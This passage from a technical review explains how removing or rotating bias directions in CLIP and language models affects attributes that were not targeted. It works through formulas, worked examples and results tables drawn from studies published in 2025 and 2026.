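Some of these problems disappear if the directions don't stand for groups of people. *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani et al., 2023) uses a theory from social psychology in which the content of stereotypes varies along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Its seed pairs include genuine–fake for warmth and smart–stupid for competence. With these pairs, established debiasing methods for word embeddings and language models achieved results on several bias benchmarks comparable to those from pairs chosen for a specific group.

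This approach can cover groups that have no word list, and it requires no data about anyone's race or religion. It also avoids having to decide how many categories an attribute has.

However, it can only remove stereotypes that involve warmth or competence. A model could represent nurses and surgeons as equally warm and equally competent and still associate one job with women and the other with men. Group membership would also remain decodable from the representation, so a later classifier could still learn to use it.

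Removing competence from a hiring model would damage it, because the model is meant to assess competence. The model in Fuentes and Mueller's hiring experiment, for example, relied heavily on a similar dimension, expertise. A developer could avoid the damage by neutralising only words that refer to groups of people, such as "immigrant" or "Muslim", and leaving "experienced" unchanged, but this would again require a list of groups.

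## Effects on attributes left off the list, 2025 and 2026

Any list of attributes leaves some out, and removing a direction for one attribute can change how a model treats the others. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these side effects in language models and in models that match images with text. The side effects were common, but many seem to come from poorly chosen directions rather than from projection itself.

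### How projection can increase other biases

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, derive one such effect for CLIP, a family of models that places images and texts in the same vector space. To search for pictures of "a friendly dog", a program computes a vector for the phrase, called the *query*, and returns the images whose vectors have the highest cosine with it. The bias of a query v towards one group over another is the difference between two cosines:

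bias = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are vectors for the two groups, such as "labrador" and "pit bull".

Suppose all three vectors have length 1, and a projection removes the part of v that lies in another attribute's subspace, such as the one for indoor and outdoor backgrounds. Write Pv for that part and r for its length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest of the query has length √(1 − r²). The cosine divides by this length, so the new bias is

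[v·(d₁ − d₂) − Pv·(d₁ − d₂)] / √(1 − r²)

The first term in the brackets is the old bias, and the second is the part of that bias from the removed subspace. If the breed vectors are orthogonal to that subspace, the second term is zero and any existing bias grows. With r = 0.6, the remaining length is 0.8, so a bias of 0.10 becomes 0.125. The same bias becomes 0.102 with r = 0.2 and 0.229 with r = 0.9.

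Gerych and colleagues expect near-orthogonality to be common, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. When the attributes overlap, the second term can matter more than the shrinking. If r is again 0.6 and 0.06 of the bias of 0.10 came from the removed subspace, the other 0.04 grows to 0.05, so the bias halves. If the removed part instead contributed −0.06, the remaining 0.16 grows to 0.20, so the bias doubles. A developer who never measures breed bias can't tell which of these has happened.

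### Rotating instead of removing

The alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, *WRING* (weighted rotational debiasing), replaces the removed part with a neutral one of the same length:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

The unit vector w lies in the removed subspace and has the same cosine with every group's vector. If the group vectors are the columns of a matrix A, then w is A(AᵀA)⁻¹1 scaled to unit length, where 1 is a column of ones. The new query has the same length as the old one, so its cosine with any vector orthogonal to the subspace stays the same.

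For example, let "indoors" be (1, 0, 0), "outdoors" (0, 1, 0) and the query (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projection gives (0, 0, 0.8), and the cosine with the third axis rises from 0.8 to 1. WRING gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which is equally similar to both backgrounds and still has a cosine of 0.8 with the third axis.

However, this projection removes more than it needs to, because it deletes the whole plane containing the two backgrounds, including what they have in common. Removing only the difference between them, as Mean Projection does, gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.8). This vector is also equally similar to both backgrounds, but its length is 0.91, so other biases grow by 10% instead of 25%. Gerych and colleagues don't include this version in their comparison, so part of WRING's advantage may come from keeping what the groups share.

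The tests covered three CLIP models on two sets of photographs of people (FairFace and CelebA), one of dogs and one of fashion products. Each test applied debiasing to one attribute, such as race, and measured bias in another, such as gender. The queries for people were words like "elegant", "bossy" and "immigrant". Bias means the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole dataset. The group vectors came either from text prompts, such as descriptions of men and women, or from averages of labelled images. Each table cell lists the three models' results in the same order.

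| Method | Source of group vectors | Bias on the treated attribute | Change in bias on the untreated attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.167, 0.135, 0.145 | – |
| Projection | Text | 0.150, 0.161, 0.162 | −0.6%, −0.3%, +0.6% |
| WRING | Text | 0.152, 0.158, 0.153 | −0.8%, +1.0%, +0.3% |
| Projection | Images | 0.048, 0.047, 0.040 | +26.7%, +20.8%, +5.3% |
| WRING | Images | 0.048, 0.045, 0.044 | +0.4%, −1.5%, +1.6% |

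With image vectors, both methods removed about two thirds of the bias they targeted, but only projection made the other bias much worse. With text vectors, neither method had much effect. The source of the vectors therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between projecting and rotating. One possible reason is that the researchers subtracted neutral prompts from the text vectors but describe no such step for the images. The average photograph of a man and the average photograph of a woman have much in common, and projection would remove all of it.

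Projection's side effects also varied widely. On CelebA, with ViT-L/14 and words for behaviour, removing race changed the gender bias by 20.5 percentage points, while removing gender changed the race bias by 0.4. WRING changed each by about 0.5 percentage points. CelebA has no race labels, so the researchers used CLIP to assign them, which makes these figures less certain.

WRING didn't protect every untreated attribute. In a test of recognising hair colour after treatment for gender, it raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 72.8% to 80.6%, compared with 78.9% for projection. But the accuracy gap between skin tones grew from 5.3 points to 8.9 with WRING and to 6.4 with projection. For the fashion images, the paper focuses on retrieval accuracy, which WRING mostly maintained with image vectors. The paper concludes that it did so consistently, but in one model, treating colour lowered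 accuracy on tops from 81% to 63%.

### Systems that don't use cosine similarity

The growth factor in the formula comes entirely from dividing by the vector's length, which a linear classifier with fixed weights u doesn't do. If u is orthogonal to the removed subspace, then u·(v − Pv) = u·v, so the classifier's score doesn't change.

Many systems do adjust for length. Hard debiasing rescales every neutralised word to length 1, and language models rescale each token's vector before most of their computations. In these systems, removing a direction does increase the other biases, by an amount that depends on r. If the direction accounts for a tenth of a vector's length, removing it multiplies the other biases by 1.005. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace covered 500 of 2,048 dimensions. If a vector's squared length were spread evenly over all 2,048, removing that subspace would multiply the other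 biases by 1.15.

Even with cosine similarity, the growth factor alone can't change the results of an image search, because it multiplies all the similarities for one query equally and leaves the images in the same order. The table's figures are based on the groups that appear among the top results, so the increases must have another cause.

Debiasing can strengthen the effect of an attribute left off the list, probably because projection removes one influence on the ranking and leaves the rest to decide it. Suppose a search gives dogs 0.3 points for being outdoors and 0.1 for being labradors, and there are equally many labradors and pit bulls in each setting. The top half of the results then consists of all the outdoor dogs, half of them labradors. Once the background is removed from the score, every labrador ranks above every pit bull, so the top half is all labradors. Being a labrador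 is still worth 0.1 points, but the larger background difference no longer outweighs it. This happens with both dot products and cosines, so ignoring vector length doesn't prevent it.

WRING would have the same effect as projection in this example, because it gives every dog the same score for its background, so the order depends only on breed. WRING's better results on real photographs must therefore depend on variation that the example leaves out, such as how typical each photograph is of the dataset.

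### Removing too many directions

How much a projection removes from other attributes also depends on the number of directions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured this on FairFace, whose labels cover seven races, two genders and nine age bands. Their method, *Subspace Projection Debiasing*, finds directions with INLP and projects them out of 512-dimensional CLIP vectors. It then calculates a single component in the removed subspace from faces that were hard for a classifier to label, and adds it to every vector. Like Karvonen and Marks's midpoint, this keeps the vectors closer to values the model normally produces.

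After each removal, the researchers trained new linear probes for all three attributes. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time for race, 50% for gender and 11% for age.

| Directions removed | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 5 for race | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 for gender | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
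| 10 for gender | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 5 for age | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |

Removing the first five race directions eliminated most of the linear information about race without affecting gender. Removing the next five lowered race accuracy by another 8 points and gender accuracy by 26. Removing the second five age directions lowered age accuracy by only 0.4 points, but it lowered race accuracy by 39 and gender accuracy by 38.

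Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later directions mix the treated attribute with others, and they recommend removing a moderate number. Their conclusion doesn't fit the gender results, since removing ten gender directions left race and age almost unchanged. FairFace was designed to balance race, gender and age, so associations between the labels probably don't explain the damage from removing race or age directions. The damage may come from the probes, which can rely on entries where the groups don't differ, as in the earlier example with two correlated entries. A race probe could use gender information in this way, and INLP would then remove that information.

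Removing a single direction had almost no effect in any of these tests; gender accuracy, for instance, fell only to 92.9%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the information spans several directions. But INLP's first direction also did almost nothing on the BERT biographies, where one direction chosen by R-LACE was enough. By the *LEACE* theorem, one well-chosen direction is enough to equalise the means for gender, six for race and eight for age. The experiment didn't include Mean Projection or LEACE, so it doesn't show how much of the collateral damage was avoidable.

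The comparison with an older method, SFID, is more convincing. SFID finds the 100 entries of the vector that best predict an attribute and replaces them with fixed values. Doing this for gender lowered gender accuracy by less than a point, so gender isn't confined to those entries. The researchers also argue that SFID disturbs other attributes because the lists of 100 entries overlap. Gender shares 37 entries with race and 31 with age, but race and age share only 20, about as many as two random lists of 100 out of 512 would share.

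A probe's 94.7% accuracy in predicting gender after race is removed doesn't rule out an increase in gender bias, because a probe can predict an attribute equally well whether that attribute has a small or a large influence on the ranking.

### Side effects in language models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested four techniques, two of them projections, on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured bias on all four attributes each time with StereoSet, a test in which a model chooses between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated continuations of a sentence.

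The study's main score is the percentage of items where the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, multiplied by a factor for stereotype preference. That factor is 1 if the model prefers the stereotype exactly half the time, and falls to 0 if it always or never does. The score on the targeted attribute improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. On the other attributes, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 measurements.

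These figures cover all four techniques together, and the projections were among the least successful of them even on their own targets.

| Technique | What it changes | Experiments in which stereotyping fell on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Projection at the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Activation patching | Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompting | An instruction to avoid the bias | 45.0% |
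| BiasEdit | The model's weights at one layer | 72.5% |

Neither projection reduced stereotyping in more than about half of the experiments, which is what a technique with no systematic effect would achieve. This may be because of how Chand and colleagues found their directions. They took the first principal component of the differences between last-layer vectors for phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then applied it at earlier layers, where a different direction may represent gender. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average before finding the main direction. If theirs did, it discarded the average difference between the phrases, which is the part most likely to represent gender.

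So the study provides little evidence about how successful projection affects other attributes. Its results look more like general damage. Targeting race lowered the average profession score by 3.20 points, slightly more than the 3.16 points from targeting profession itself. A control with random directions would have shown how much of this effect is related to the attributes. The religion results are also noisy because they rest on 78 items, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

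Side effects can also occur without projection. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) retrained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender, then tested them on nine attributes. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark in which half the questions give too little information to answer. For those, the correct choice is always something like "unknown".

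Average accuracy rose by 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7% in the three models, and every attribute improved when questions with and without enough information were scored together. But on the questions without enough information, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, which is hard to attribute to chance. In Llama, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability status. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes, and part of Mistral's overall gain came from answering in the required format more often.

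#### Whether one attribute can be removed alone

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most direct test of selective removal in a language model. Yan, Wu and Le wrote conversations in which users hinted at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa or using slang, and then asked for five films. GPT-4o labelled each film by its stereotypically associated group.

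The researchers calculated a direction for each attribute by averaging the difference between a model's vectors for conversations with and without hints of that attribute. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, they made the direction for one orthogonal to the direction for the other, then removed it at a few layers. They tested 18 settings, covering three models, three pairs of attributes and two choices of which attribute to remove. The share of films associated with the removed attribute fell significantly in seven settings, and in three of those the share associated with the other attribute didn't change. The table shows five of the seven.

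| Model | Hints in the conversation | Attribute removed | Change in its share of films | Change in the other's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race and gender | Race | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender and age | Gender | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender and age | Age | −0.024 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race and age | Race | −0.130 | −0.104 |

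In Mistral, removing the gender direction didn't change the effect of race, but removing the age direction made the recommendations more gendered. In Qwen, the effects of race and age fell together. Making two directions orthogonal evidently doesn't make their effects independent, since later layers can combine them again. The fixed length of the recommendation list may also contribute to the increase in Mistral, because another film replaces each one that drops out.

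The results for age are the least reliable. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's race labels for 93% of films and its gender labels for 83%, but with its age labels for only 63%.

Most of these edits also subtract much more than projection does. The researchers multiplied the subtracted component by up to 5, and the table uses whichever strength reduced the target most. A strength of 5 reverses the component and makes it four times as large. At a strength of 1, which is exact projection, removing gender from Mistral lowered the gendered share by only 0.009, which is not significant. The target fell significantly at this strength in only three of the 18 settings. In one of them, removing race from Qwen in conversations about race and age, it fell by 0.059. Random directions of matching size didn't produce that fall, so the direction does carry some information about race.

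### Limiting the side effects

One response is to treat several attributes together. For FairFace's three attributes, equalising the means takes at most 1 + 6 + 8 = 15 directions out of 512. It matters that a single projection removes them all. Suppose gender is (1, 0) and race is (0.6, 0.8), and a word's vector is (0, 1) because someone has already neutralised its gender. Projecting out race moves it to (−0.48, 0.36), so the word leans towards one gender again. Projecting out the whole subspace that the two directions span avoids this. (Information about people's gender doesn't come back this way, because a second projection can't restore what the first one deleted.)

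The evidence that treating attributes jointly works comes mostly from ordinary classifiers. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study by Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, which found that making a model fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others in 57.5% of cases on average. They also cite Wang and Yang, who found that optimising for several attributes at once gave more balanced results in healthcare predictions. Joint projection still protects only the listed attributes, and it can increase the remaining biases further because it removes more of each vector.

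Debiasing also has to be tested on combinations of attributes. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, two kinds of hint together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, hinting that a user was Black rather than white raised the share of films associated with a race by 0.26 if the user also seemed female, but by 0.10 if the user seemed male.

Removing fewer directions is the best-supported option. In the FairFace results, almost all the damage to other attributes came after the target attribute had mostly stopped improving. A developer can therefore remove directions one at a time and stop when the next one would lower another attribute's score more than the target's. Starting from mean differences instead of probe weights should bring the stopping point sooner.

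Rotation is worth trying in image search, where Gerych and colleagues tested it. Its weakness for other purposes is that it makes a vector equally similar to all groups without hiding which group the vector came from. WRING preserves the length of the replaced part, so groups that differ in that length still differ afterwards. For example, vectors that start at (0.6, 0, 0.8) in one group and (0, 0.3, 0.8) in another end up at (0.42, 0.42, 0.8) and (0.21, 0.21, 0.8), and a linear classifier can still separate them. Adding the same fixed component to every vector, as Zhao and colleagues do, also restores some of the lost length, without this problem.

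None of these methods removes the need to measure untreated attributes. Both Chand and colleagues and Paraschou and colleagues recommend testing every available attribute before and after an edit. Evaluators should report whether each bias rose or fell, whereas Gerych and colleagues' main measure gives only the size of the change. They should also report each kind of question separately, because averaging would hide a loss like the one for physical appearance. Not every change is harmful. Yan and colleagues note that recommending suitable films to a child is a useful response to age.

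Attributes without labels can't be tested this way, but it is possible to limit how much they could have changed. If a projection removes a part of length r from a query of length 1, the query's cosine with any other vector changes by at most

√(2 − 2√(1 − r²))

The similarity to any group changes by at most 0.10 when r is 0.1 and at most 0.63 when r is 0.6. A small r therefore guarantees a small change in similarity to every group, including groups nobody considered. In a language model, this guarantee holds only at the edited layer, because later layers can amplify a small change.
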